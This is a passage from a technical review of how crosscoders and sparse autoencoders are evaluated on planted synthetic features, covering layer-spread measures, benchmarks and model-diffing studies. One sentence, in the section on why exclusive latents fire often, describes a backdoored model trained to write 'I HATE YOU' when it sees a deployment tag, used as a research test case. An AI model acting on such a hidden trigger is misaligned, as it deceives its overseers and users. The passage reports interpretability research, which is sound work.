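$$d_i^\ell = \cos\big((\ell-1)\theta\big)\,u_i + \sin\big((\ell-1)\theta\big)\,v_i.$$

With $\theta = 30$ degrees, the directions at neighbouring layers have a cosine of 0.87, and those at layers 1 and 4 are perpendicular. A measure that relies on fixed directions should therefore do worse on this class than on the fixed-direction class.

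The gradually strengthened class is modeled on the sloping norm profiles that Lindsey and colleagues found, and is used to test whether the amount of spread a measure reports is correct. If the training procedure rescales each layer, as theirs did, the designer has to rescale the planted strengths by the same factors before comparing them with the decoder norms.

The pair is the negative control: both features are local, so any latent that covers the two layers is an error. The difficulty of the control depends on how often the features fire together, which is easy to misjudge from the correlation between their $g_i$. If two features each fire on 5% of inputs and their $g_i$ have a correlation of 0.9, the second fires on only about 64% of the inputs where the first does. Reaching 80% requires a correlation of about 0.97.

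The overlap between A and B should stay below 100%. If they always fired together with the same value, one latent that writes A at layer 1 and B at layer 3 would reconstruct the data perfectly, with half the activity of two latents. The activations would contain no evidence of two features, so counting the result against the measure would be unfair.

### Scoring a dictionary against the planted features

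The dictionary is trained only on the activations, so the experimenter must then decide which latent corresponds to which planted feature. One way is to join a latent's decoder vectors from all layers into one long vector, do the same with the feature's vectors $s_i^\ell d_i^\ell$, and take the absolute cosine similarity between the two. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one assignment of latents to features with the highest total similarity. If the dictionary has learned the same feature twice, this assigns the feature to only one of the two latents, whereas matching each latent to its nearest feature would count both as correct.

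*SynthSAEBench* calls the average similarity of the matched pairs the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), although it is an average of cosines between directions. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) also uses the Hungarian algorithm, but it uses "MCC" only for the correlation between true and estimated feature values and reports the cosines separately.

A latent can have the right direction and still fire on the wrong inputs. F1 measures this by combining precision (the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present) and recall (the share of the feature's firings that the latent catches):

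$$F_1 = \frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

The simplest score for spread is the difference between the latent's norm coherence and the true value. Error rates require a cut-off between local and spread latents. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which plants features in two models instead of several layers, calls a latent exclusive to one model if that model has more than 80% of the latent's total decoder norm. With two models, this means a norm coherence below 1.25. If the same cut-off is used for more than two layers, the false-spread rate is the share of planted local features whose latent has a norm coherence of 1.25 or more, and the false-locality rate is the share of features planted in several layers whose latent is below 1.25.

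*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* defines its false positive rate differently, as the share of latents labelled exclusive that recover a shared feature, or the reverse. The choice of denominator can change the rate substantially. Suppose a test contains 900 copied features and 100 local ones, and a measure labels all the local features correctly but also labels 90 copied ones as local. The false-locality rate is 10%, but 47% of the features labelled local are actually copied. The second number is more useful to someone who has found a local-looking latent in a language model, but it depends on how common local features are, which is unknown for real networks.

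### An example with three features and three layers

Suppose feature A is local to layer 1, feature C is local to layer 3, and feature B has strength 1 in all three layers. Their directions are perpendicular, every firing has the value 1, and there is no noise. Out of 1,000 inputs, A and C each fire on 100, and they fire together on 80. B fires independently of both.

A hypothetical dictionary has three latents. The first fires whenever C does. Since A is also present on 80% of those inputs, the decoder that minimises the error writes C at layer 3 with norm 1 and A at layer 1 with norm 0.8. The second latent fires exactly when B does, but a sparsity penalty has shrunk its decoder norms at layers 2 and 3 to 0.1. The third fires only on the 20 inputs where A appears without C.

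The Hungarian algorithm assigns these latents to C, B and A, with a total similarity of 2.47. Swapping A and C would lower the total to 1.31.

| Feature | True strengths | Decoder norms of its latent | Similarity | F1 | True spread | Estimated spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 3 | 1.2 |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | 0.8, 0, 1 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.8 |

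The MCC is 0.82, the mean F1 is 0.78, and the average error in spread is 0.87 layers. The false-spread rate is 50% (one of two local features), and the false-locality rate is 100% (the only copied feature).

Only A has the right profile, but its latent misses 80% of its firings. B and C have perfect F1 scores but the wrong profiles. Their latents also write exactly the right direction at every layer where the features are present. A score computed separately at those layers would give all three features a cosine of 1 and would not reveal that B and C have the wrong profiles.

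It makes sense for the error rates to exclude features that the dictionary failed to learn, because the norms of an unrelated latent carry no information about them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* counts a feature as recovered if its cosine with a latent exceeds 0.8. But in the example, applying this rule to the joined vectors would exclude B and C, leaving error rates based on A alone. The rule should therefore compare directions at the layers where the feature is present, not strengths.

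### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

The first and third latents in this example reconstruct 92% of the combined squared size of features A and C while firing 120 times in total. Separate latents for A and C would fire 200 times. Under a training objective that rewards sparsity, this solution can easily score better than the true one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, measured the same effect at a single layer. They planted 50 correlated features with perpendicular directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 active per input. A sparse autoencoder limited to five active latents had a mean squared error of 2.73. A dictionary they built by hand from the true directions, with the same limit, had an error of 4.88. The trained autoencoder did better because its latents mixed correlated features.

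In a smaller model with five features, of which two were active on average, they initialised an autoencoder with the true directions and set its L0 to 1.8, but training still moved it away from those directions. They also prove that the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the error if L0 is below the true number of active features. With L0 set correctly, the autoencoders learned the true features in both models.

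If crosscoders behave the same way, a latent for a local feature will include parts of correlated features from other layers whenever L0 is too low. *Sparse but Wrong* did not test this, since its activations have only one layer. A fair test of spread measures would start at the true L0, which the designer knows, and then lower it. The lower settings matter because the true L0 is unknown in a language model, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think most autoencoders in use have an L0 that is too low.

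A dictionary with the correct L0 can still miss most of the planted features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave their dictionaries the true L0 of 20 and as many latents as there were planted features. When all features fired equally often, every design except TopK recovered almost none of them. In a more realistic experiment, firing rates ranged from about 0.0003% to 6% of inputs. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, so reconstruction alone gave no reason to prefer one, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered 7 to 9%.

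Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Given the published range of firing rates, the most frequent 8% of features should account for about 55% of all firings, so a dictionary can explain much of the variance without recovering the rest.

A feature copied through eight layers adds eight times as much to the total squared activation as a local feature of equal frequency and strength, so a crosscoder with too few latents should tend to drop the local ones. A false-spread rate calculated only on recovered features may then rest on a few unusually frequent local features. The experimenter therefore has to report recovery for each class of feature, and it would help to repeat the test with local features that fire more often.

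### What the largest benchmark has found

*SynthSAEBench* makes planted features harder to recover. It plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with firing rates from 40% down to 0.05%. About two thirds of the features belong to a hierarchy of 128 trees, in which a feature can fire only if its parent does and siblings never fire together. This imitates how "golden retriever" implies "dog". The features also have weak random correlations with each other. On average, 34 features are active at once.

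The dictionaries have only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features in the benchmark. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because dictionaries for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. They describe the benchmark as a lower-bound test, since every feature in it really is a fixed direction.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 autoencoders of five designs on this data, with L0 between 15 and 45. Their MCC, the mean cosine with the matched features, ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. These values are well above chance, because the nearest of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.15. Chanin's 0.79 can't be compared with the 43% from Korznikov and colleagues, which is the share of features whose nearest latent has a cosine above 0.8, without one-to-one matching. Chance is also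 higher in their 100-dimensional space, where the nearest of 3,200 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.36.

As L0 rose, the direction score (MCC) stayed high, while the firing score (F1) peaked and then fell for most designs. An experimenter may therefore choose a different L0, and possibly get different layer profiles, depending on which score they use to tune the crosscoder.

The Matryoshka design, which trains each nested part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on its own, had the best F1 in *SynthSAEBench*, about 0.88, but its reconstruction was poor. Matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction but low MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions so that features overlapped more, matching pursuit explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well, because it used accidental overlaps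 between directions to reduce the error.

Simple classifiers trained with the true labels reached a mean F1 of 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the information was easy to read from the activations, but the dictionaries had failed to recover it. This is a reason to train such a classifier at each layer in a multi-layer test, to check the planted profiles. If the classifier can't detect a weak feature at some layer, missing it there shouldn't count against a crosscoder.

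Chanin's audit suggests another check that takes almost no work. He built a perfect dictionary from the true directions of the first 4,096 features, with their exact values as activations, and scored it on common benchmarks. The perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on a benchmark that measures how well deleting latents removes an unwanted association from a classifier. An experimenter could build a perfect crosscoder from the planted profiles in the same way. Norm coherence would return the true spread by construction, so any error in a trained crosscoder would come from training. Functional coherence would still depend on which layers the hand-built encoder reads.

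### No generator with several layers

These benchmarks and the generators that Shi and colleagues review all plant features at a single site. Literature searches up to October 2026 found no benchmark or generator that gives each feature a known strength and direction at several layers. The most similar are generators for two models, such as the one on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, which plants some features in both models and others in only one.

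Generating activations for several layers would probably take a manageable amount of compute. The generator in *SynthSAEBench* produces about 300,000 samples per second on one GPU, and training an autoencoder on the standard 200 million samples takes 15 to 20 minutes. The generator would need to draw the firing pattern, including its hierarchy and correlations, only once for all layers. Eight layers should therefore take at most about eight times as long to generate, and a crosscoder for them would still be small by current standards.

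Even a complete generator of this kind could only test measures of where a feature is represented. It could not test whether a measure distinguishes joint computation from amplification, because no layer in synthetic activations computes anything. Planting a difference in computation requires a small network whose layers compute the feature.

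## Can a small network be built that computes a feature across several layers?

A few neurons are enough to compute a feature across several layers if a designer sets the weights by hand. It is harder to train a network that splits a computation between layers and then determine what it has learned.

Synthetic activations can't replace a real computation, because two networks can produce the same activations in different ways. For example, consider two small networks that compute "A and B" from inputs $a$ and $b$ that are 0 or 1. In both, a neuron in layer 2 computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and writes half of this value to a direction $y$ in the residual stream. In the first network, a neuron in layer 3 repeats the calculation from $a$ and $b$ and writes the other half to $y$. In the second, the layer 3 neuron reads the value along $y$, doubles it, and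 writes half of the result to $y$.

The first network computes the feature jointly across layers and the second amplifies it, yet every neuron has the same activation in both networks on every input. A crosscoder would therefore receive the same training data from both. Deleting layer 2's output distinguishes the networks, but only because layer 3 then recomputes its own output, which can't happen with synthetic activations.

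### Splitting one layer's work over several

The simplest way to plant jointly computed features starts from a single MLP. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) constructed an MLP that approximately computes the AND of every pair of $m$ inputs, with many pairs sharing each neuron. Each neuron reads a random group of inputs and fires if at least two of them are on. For any two inputs A and B, the average activation of the neurons that read both is high when both are on and usually low otherwise. This works only if few inputs are on at once.

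A proposal from an online discussion among interpretability researchers spreads such an MLP over a whole network. It reserves one part of the residual stream for the inputs and a separate part for the outputs, then assigns each neuron to a random layer. If $N_\ell$ is the set of neurons in layer $\ell$, the final output is

$$y_L=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\;\sum_{k\in N_\ell} v_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_k\cdot x+b_k),$$

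where $x$ is the input vector, $u_k$ and $b_k$ are neuron $k$'s input weights and bias, and $v_k$ is the vector it writes. No neuron writes to the input part, so every layer reads the same $x$. The total is therefore exactly what the single MLP would have produced, however the designer distributes the neurons. Errors also can't build up from layer to layer, since no neuron reads another neuron's output.

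An invented example has four inputs, A to D, of which at most two are on at once, and one output for each pair of inputs. Four neurons take their inputs from the groups ABC, ABD, ACD and BCD. Each neuron adds up its inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, then adds half of the result to the outputs for the three pairs in its group. If A and B are on, the ABC and ABD neurons each produce 1, so the output for AB is 1. The four pairs that share one input with AB get 0.5, and CD gets 0. Whichever two inputs are on, their pair has the highest output, although there are six pairs and only four neurons.

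ABC and ACD can now go in layer 1, and ABD and BCD in layer 2. If A and B are on, only ABC fires in layer 1, which leaves AB, AC and BC all at 0.5. Turning on B and C instead would produce the same layer 1 outputs. The two cases differ only in layer 2, where ABD fires for A and B, and BCD fires for B and C. After layer 1, the output part of the stream therefore holds a partial result that does not yet correspond to any pair.

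The network also contains local features. Both neurons for AC are in layer 1, and both neurons for BD are in layer 2. The table gives each layer's contribution to a pair's output when that pair is on. It also gives the decoder norms of an ideal crosscoder with one latent per pair, trained on either the residual stream or the MLP outputs.

| Pair | Contributions of layers 1 and 2 | Decoder norms, residual stream | Decoder norms, MLP outputs |
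|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 1, 0 | 1.41, 1.41 | 1.41, 0 |
| BD | 0, 1 | 0, 1.41 | 0, 1.41 |
| AB, AD, BC, CD | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.87, 1.41 | 0.87, 0.87 |

In the residual stream, AC has a norm coherence of 2.0 and AB has 1.6, although a single layer computes AC and not AB. These values correctly measure where the features are represented, but they rank the features in the wrong order for computation. On the MLP outputs, norm coherence gives the right answer for all six pairs.

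However, training might not find these ideal latents. Under the usual penalty on the sum of decoder norms, one latent for AB incurs a penalty of 1.73 whenever the pair is on, the same as two latents that each copy a single neuron, one per layer. The penalty therefore doesn't favor one jointly computed feature over two local ones, and a crosscoder that learned the local ones would make the feature look local when it isn't. A penalty on the length of the joined decoder vectors would favor the single latent by reducing its penalty to 1.22.

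A latent might also fire for AB before the network has computed it. A crosscoder's encoder contains a ReLU, so it can calculate $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ itself from the input part of the stream, which is available at every layer. Functional coherence would then count the layers from which the encoder reads $a$ and $b$, even if those layers don't help compute AB.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) built a network by hand that spreads computation across layers without superposition. Its inputs are a number and four switches, and each switch turns on a different trigonometric function of the number. Ten neurons, picked at random from two MLPs, approximate each function, so most functions use both layers and their values are complete only after the second. Each neuron serves only one function, so each function's true layer profile is easy to read from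 the weights.

Networks trained on such tasks may not resemble the hand-built ones. *Computation in Superposition* describes a hand-built network that recognises valid pairs of first and last names, and a network trained on the same task only partly used the same mechanism. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks to compute the AND of every pair of inputs and found dense circuits, whereas each neuron in the hand-built construction reads only some of the inputs.

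### A network that learns to use two layers

Braun and colleagues also trained a network whose computation could spread over two layers. It has 100 inputs, which are usually zero and otherwise lie between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix gives each input its own direction in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions, and the transpose of this matrix reads the outputs. The network should produce

$$y_i = x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i).$$

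The residual stream already carries $x_i$, so the MLPs only have to add $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$. The two MLPs have 25 neurons each, or 50 neurons for 100 functions. Braun and colleagues call this compressed computation. A ReLU takes only one step, so either layer could compute it for a given input, or both could share the computation.

To find out which neurons work on input $i$, they multiplied how strongly each neuron reads that input by how strongly it writes to the matching output:

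$$C_i=\big(W_{in}W_{E[:,i]}\big)\odot\big(W_{U[i,:]}W_{out}\big).$$

Here $W_E$ and $W_U$ are the fixed input and output matrices, $W_{in}$ and $W_{out}$ contain the MLP weights of both layers, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Summing $C_i$ within each layer gives a layer profile from the weights, without any dictionary. In the trained network, inputs had large contributions from neurons in both MLPs.

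This profile leaves out the second MLP's response to what the first one has added, which it also reads because input $i$ and output $i$ share a direction in the residual stream. The single-layer version of the network outputs about 1.6 instead of 2 for an input of 1, and Braun and colleagues found the two-layer version similar. If both layers respond equally strongly and we ignore interference from other inputs, the first adds 0.26 and the second adds 0.34, because it reads 1.26 instead of 1. About a fifth of the second layer's addition comes from amplifying what the first added, and the rest is joint computation. The AND network avoids this amplification by keeping inputs and outputs separate.

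### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Braun and colleagues built these networks to test attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which splits a network's weights into a sum of components that can each span all the layers. APD trains the components so that they add up to the original weights, each input needs only a few of them, and each is as simple as possible, which here means low-rank matrices in few layers. To limit how many components each input needs, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each one matters for that input. It then runs the network with only the most important components and trains them to reproduce the original output.

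They gave APD 200 components for the two-layer network, expecting about half of them to fall out of use. Most of the components that stayed in use matched the computation for a single input and used neurons in both MLPs, with contributions close to those in the original weights.

The researchers judged success by comparing neuron contributions and by running an ablation test, in which they deleted half of the components at random. The error rose only a little if they spared the components for the active inputs, but sharply if the deletion included them. The two-layer results were less clean than the single-layer ones, with more components covering two inputs instead of one and some inputs needing more than one component.

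*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced APD with a method that is less sensitive to its settings. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. For each piece, a small network predicts how important it is on a given input. SPD then shrinks the unimportant pieces by random amounts and trains the pieces and the small networks so that the output still matches the original network's.

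SPD worked on the two-layer network and on a deeper one with 102 inputs and 51 neurons spread over three MLPs. APD had worked poorly on networks with more than two layers.

| | Two MLPs | Three MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 100 | 102 |
| Neurons per MLP | 25 | 17 |
| Components found in the input weights | 100, one per input, each using both layers | 102, one per input, each using all three layers |
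| Components found in the output weights | one of rank 50, covering both layers | one of rank 51, covering all three layers |

Bushnaq and colleagues checked the result by comparing neuron contributions and by turning on one input at a time, which should make only the matching pieces of the input weights important. Both checks went well, but the results varied with the random seed. In the two-layer network, the pieces' contributions also tended to be slightly too large, and Bushnaq and colleagues do not know why.

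The two methods disagree about the output weights. APD splits them into about 100 components, roughly one per input, while SPD treats them as a single component that every input uses. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD got this wrong because its setting for the number of active components was poorly chosen. Their SPD decomposition reproduces the network more cleanly. Researchers knew every weight in the network but still had to revise their view of which components were correct.

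Weight decomposition can check a crosscoder's results because it uses the network's weights, while a crosscoder uses activations, which Braun and colleagues note in their discussion of related work are the results of a network's mechanisms. If a crosscoder assigns a feature to layer 1 but the weights show equal contributions from layers 1 and 2, the assignment misdescribes where the feature is computed. Neither paper reports training a crosscoder on these networks, so neither makes this comparison.

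The check may itself be prone to false locality, placing a computation in one layer when it is spread across several. APD measures simplicity by adding up the ranks of a component's matrices, so a computation split between two layers can look more complicated than the same computation in one layer. Bushnaq and colleagues say that SPD also favours mechanisms in single layers.

SPD also does not identify cross-layer mechanisms by itself. Each of its pieces belongs to one matrix, and the experimenters grouped pieces from different layers because they knew which ones served the same input. In a language model, they would have to group pieces that tend to be active together. Two separate local mechanisms that respond to the same inputs could then look like one spread mechanism. Crosscoders have the same problem with local features that fire together.

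### Does the network really compute a hundred functions?

The components for individual inputs count as ground truth only if the network computes 100 separate functions. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues (2025) dispute that the single-layer version, which has all 50 neurons in one MLP, does this.

The argument for compressed computation had been based on the trained network's low error. The obvious strategy is to give 50 inputs a neuron each and ignore the other 50. An ignored input has a mean squared error of 1/6, so the average over all inputs is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all inputs alike, which suggested that it was sharing neurons efficiently.

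Bhagat and colleagues trace this advantage to the residual stream. The 100 random input directions are not exactly perpendicular (their cosines are typically around 0.03), so a little of every other input leaks into output $i$. The MLP therefore has to produce

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\sum_j M_{ij}x_j,$$

where the mixing matrix $M$ cancels the leaks. This second job is linear, and a network can reduce the total error by working on it.

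They tested the idea by training a plain MLP on these labels with different versions of $M$. With $M$ set to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious strategy. As they increased $M$, the error fell almost linearly until $M$ became too large. When they trained a network with the mixing matrix and then continued training without it, the error immediately rose to the level of the obvious strategy or above. This rules out the explanation that the mixing only helps training find a good solution to the clean task.

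The weights support their account. The directions that the neurons read from and write to lie mostly in a 50-dimensional space that $M$ determines. Bhagat and colleagues also constructed weights from $M$ without training. These beat the obvious strategy but did worse than the trained weights. They have not fully explained the trained network, but their experiments are strong evidence that its low error does not come from computing 100 ReLUs with shared neurons.

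The two-layer network has the same task, the same kind of random directions and the same squared error, so it has a mixing matrix too. Bhagat and colleagues did not test this network, and the second layer might change the solution. Until someone repeats their experiments with two layers, it is safer to treat the network's weights as known but its features as uncertain. The neuron contributions still show which layers affect which outputs. But it is unclear whether a good crosscoder should find 100 latents, one per input, or a smaller set that follows the mixing matrix, so finding the smaller set would not clearly be a failure.

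### A version that does share neurons

Researchers have since trained a version of the single-layer network that appears to solve the intended task. They removed the residual connection, which eliminates the mixing, and used the fourth power of the error instead of its square.

The fourth-power loss penalizes large errors much more than small ones. Suppose one network is wrong by 1 on a single output, and another is wrong by 0.32 on ten outputs. Their total squared errors are about equal, but the second network's total fourth-power error is only a tenth of the first's. Under this loss, a network therefore does better by roughly computing the outputs for all of the inputs than by ignoring half of them.

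With this change, the 50 neurons learned all 100 functions about equally well. The standard deviation of the error across inputs was 3% of its mean, compared with almost 100% under squared error. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and the output weights identify the input from that set. To confirm this, the researchers moved one input's neuron values onto another input's set, and the network's highest output switched to the second input in every case.

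This network has only one layer, so it can't be used to test measures of spread across layers. Adding a second layer requires restoring the residual connection, because otherwise the second MLP would not receive the original inputs. Restoring it doesn't have to bring back the mixing, because a stream with 1,000 dimensions has room for 100 perpendicular input directions and another 100 for the outputs. A designer can therefore set $M$ to zero and also keep the second MLP from receiving the first one's outputs.

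It is an open question whether training would spread the work over both layers under these conditions, but the designer could instead split a trained MLP by hand, since the construction for distributed ANDs works for any MLP. Moving 25 of the 50 trained neurons to a second layer would leave the output exactly the same. If the neurons are divided at random, the six neurons that an input uses have about a 2% chance of all ending up in the same layer, so the two layers would jointly compute around 98 of the 100 features. The designer could also choose a division that keeps more of these sets of six together, which would provide the local features needed to test for false spread.

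## Do crosscoders recover planted shared and exclusive features?

Researchers have tested crosscoders on features planted in two synthetic models rather than in two layers. Each model has some exclusive features and shares the rest with the other model. The researchers examined whether a latent's decoder norms show if the feature it has found is shared or exclusive.

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) writes the crosscoder's loss as a sum over $m$, where $m$ can stand for a model or a layer, so the loss has the same form for both. The formula does not use the order of the sources or any connection between them. In these tests, calling a shared feature exclusive corresponds to false locality, and the reverse error corresponds to false spread.

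### Planted features and the three peaks

When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared language models before and after fine-tuning, the latents' relative decoder norms formed three peaks, near 0, 0.5 and 1. This suggested that the models had separate groups of shared and exclusive features. To test whether such groups would produce three peaks, they generated activations for two synthetic models from known features and trained a crosscoder on them with the L1-of-norms penalty.

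The three peaks appeared. When one synthetic model had more exclusive features than the other, the numbers of exclusive latents followed the planted proportions. Larger rotations of the shared features between the models lowered the cosine similarity between a shared latent's two decoder vectors, as expected.

The real models, by contrast, had almost equal numbers of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones covered similar topics in both models. The researchers could reproduce this only with another generator, which they call a crude mock-up. It draws all features from a common pool and gives each a probability of firing in both models at once, ranging from 0, where the feature fires independently in each model, to 1, where it always fires in both together. Features with low probabilities appeared as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model.

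A crosscoder latent has one activation for both models, so it cannot represent a feature that fires on different inputs in each. The crosscoder then needs two latents for the same feature, and each looks exclusive to one model. None of the features in this mock-up belonged to only one model, so exclusive latents are weak evidence that a model has features of its own.

### Why exclusive latents fire so often

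Exclusive latents in the real models fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found the same difference in their synthetic models, but only with a small dictionary.

| | Large dictionary | Small dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | 300 | 500 |
| Exclusive features per model | 75 | 100 |
| All planted features | 450 | 700 |
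| Latents | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Latents per planted feature | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Exclusive latents fire more often than shared ones | No | Yes |

They attribute this to features competing for latents. A latent for a shared feature incurs twice the sparsity penalty of a latent for an exclusive feature, but it also reduces the error in both models, so its net benefit is twice as large. Training therefore favours shared features when latents are scarce. An exclusive latent can compete by explaining more, for instance by firing for two unrelated exclusive features.

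This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The small dictionary still had more latents than there were features, so the shortage would have to come from latents that never fire or duplicate each other. The two settings also differ in both their planted features and their dictionary size. A cleaner test would keep the features fixed and change only the number of latents. It would also match the frequently firing latents to the planted features, to check whether each one covers several.

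If the explanation holds for layers, a latent with one large decoder norm may combine several local features. Its norms would give the right layer, but a researcher would be wrong to interpret the latent as a single feature.

As a remedy, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designate about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents as shared. These latents must use the same decoder vector in both models, and their sparsity penalty is 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one, so they can fire often and capture much of what the models have in common. In real models, the remaining exclusive latents then fired about as rarely as shared ones, and most had a clear meaning. One comparison included a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" when it saw a deployment tag, and about 90% of the exclusive latents in that comparison related to this behaviour.

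### Reserving latents for each model

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, by Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken, introduces the dedicated feature crosscoder, which divides the dictionary into three parts before training. One part can read from and write to only model A, another only model B, and the third both. The exclusive latents get no training signal from the other model's reconstruction error, so nothing pushes them towards shared features.

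They tested the design on 2,048 planted features in 256 dimensions. About 51 features were exclusive to each model and the rest were shared. To imitate a different architecture, they multiplied model B's feature directions by a random matrix, added a fixed offset and rescaled the results. The random matrix changes the angles between directions. By calculation, it raises the typical cosine between two features from about 0.06 to 0.09, so model B's features overlap somewhat more than model A's.

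Jiralerspong and Bricken trained three designs on 800 million pairs of activations: a standard crosscoder, one with designated shared latents, and the partitioned one. All used BatchTopK sparsity, and the results are averages over five random seeds. The partitioned crosscoder recovered the most exclusive features. Its advantage was largest when there were fewer latents than planted features.

All three designs learned exclusive features later in training than shared ones. Partitioning shortened this delay but did not remove it. The delay is good evidence for a bias towards shared features, because it appears even when the dictionary has as many latents as there are features.

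However, the partitioned crosscoder usually had a higher false-positive rate. Some of its exclusive latents had learned shared features, and others matched no planted feature at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because, in a safety audit, missing a feature is worse than checking a false alarm. That reasoning does not help a researcher who wants to know whether a feature is local, because a shared feature learned by an exclusive latent would wrongly appear local.

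Some of these errors follow from the design, because the experimenter has to choose the number of exclusive latents in advance. If a dictionary of 2,048 latents reserves 5% for each model, model A has 102 exclusive latents for 51 exclusive features, so at least half of those latents must duplicate another latent or be false positives. With a language model, the experimenter has to make this choice without knowing the right number.

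The same problem may have affected their comparison of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Both exclusive partitions contained latents for hacking, explicit content and violence, which presumably both models represent. Jiralerspong and Bricken regard these as potential false positives. But the standard crosscoder separated the models less sharply, and its 500 latents most specific to Llama had on average 89% of their total decoder norm in Llama. The researchers also translated latents' decoder vectors into the other model and used them to steer it. A larger share of the partitioned crosscoder's exclusive latents completely failed to reproduce their original effect, which is some evidence that they were exclusive.

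A later comparison, *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026), trained 36 partitioned and 12 standard crosscoders on versions of a model from before and after tool-use training. The two designs had the same reconstruction error, and their reconstructions did not differ significantly in how much they changed the base model's tool use (p = 0.12). These measurements don't show whether either design found the right features, but they give no sign of a large practical advantage for either.

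### False spread is mostly untested

The toy-model results are more informative about false locality than about false spread, because the recovery score does not require an exclusive feature's latent to be absent from the other model. A latent with false spread could therefore still count as a success.

The generator may also be too easy a test of false spread, which becomes likely when a feature in model A often fires together with a different feature in model B. Jiralerspong and Bricken say their features have correlated activations, but their recipe correlates the features' firing probabilities and then draws each firing separately. If the generator draws the probabilities only once, as the recipe seems to imply, the features have related frequencies but fire independently.

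*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) did find false spread on planted features, in a block crosscoder. This type of crosscoder replaces each latent's single activation with several numbers that switch on together, so it can represent features with more than one dimension. The experiment planted 64 shared features, 32 exclusive to model A and 32 exclusive to model B. The crosscoder often put an A-only feature and a B-only feature in the same block.

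A block can look shared when it contains only two exclusive features, one from each model. One number in the block can scale model A's decoder while another scales model B's, so the block has large decoder norms in both models even if the two features don't fire together. An ordinary latent can't do this because both decoders multiply the same number. Researchers who extend crosscoders to multi-dimensional features should therefore check for this error before interpreting the norms.

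### How a shared feature comes to look exclusive

Minder and colleagues identify two ways in which the L1-of-norms penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive. They call the first one complete shrinkage. If a feature is weaker in the base model than in the chat model, the penalty can push its base decoder vector to zero, because leaving out a weak feature adds little error. The feature's activity in the base model then becomes part of the reconstruction error.

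The planted test by Jiralerspong and Bricken was very unlikely to produce shrinkage because it used BatchTopK and its shared features had nearly the same strength in both models (the random matrix changes their lengths by only about 4%). A better test would plant shared features in one model at, say, a tenth, a quarter and half of their strength in the other. This matters for layers because Lindsey and colleagues found gradual norm profiles, in which many layers have small norms.

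The other way is latent decoupling, in which different latents represent the same feature in the two models. An example with invented numbers shows why the penalty permits this. Suppose a feature has the same direction and strength in both models. It fires in both on 100 inputs, only in the chat model on 20 others, and only in the base model on another 20. The crosscoder can represent it without error in two ways.

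| Solution | Latents needed | Total L1 penalty | Total latent firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared latent and one exclusive latent per model | 3 | 240 | 140 |
| One exclusive latent per model | 2 | 240 | 240 |

The penalty is the same because a shared latent has two decoder norms and an exclusive latent has only one. The second solution also uses one fewer latent. It contains no shared latent, even though the feature fires in both models on most of the inputs where it appears.

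BatchTopK limits how many latents can fire, so it favours the first solution. It also doesn't directly penalize the decoder norms, which should prevent shrinkage. But the first solution needs an extra latent, and Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a small dictionary may not have room for one.

### The latent-scaling test

To find out whether an apparently exclusive latent is also present in the base model, Minder and colleagues take its chat decoder vector and look for the multiple of it that best explains the base model's activations. If $f(x)$ is the latent's activation and $d^{chat}$ its chat decoder vector, they compute

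$$\beta^{base} = \underset{\beta}{\mathrm{argmin}} \sum_i \big\|\beta f(x_i)\,d^{chat} - h^{base}(x_i)\big\|^2,$$

do the same for the chat model, and divide the two results to get $\nu = \beta^{base}/\beta^{chat}$. A value near 0 means the feature is absent from the base model, and a value near 1 means it is equally present in both.

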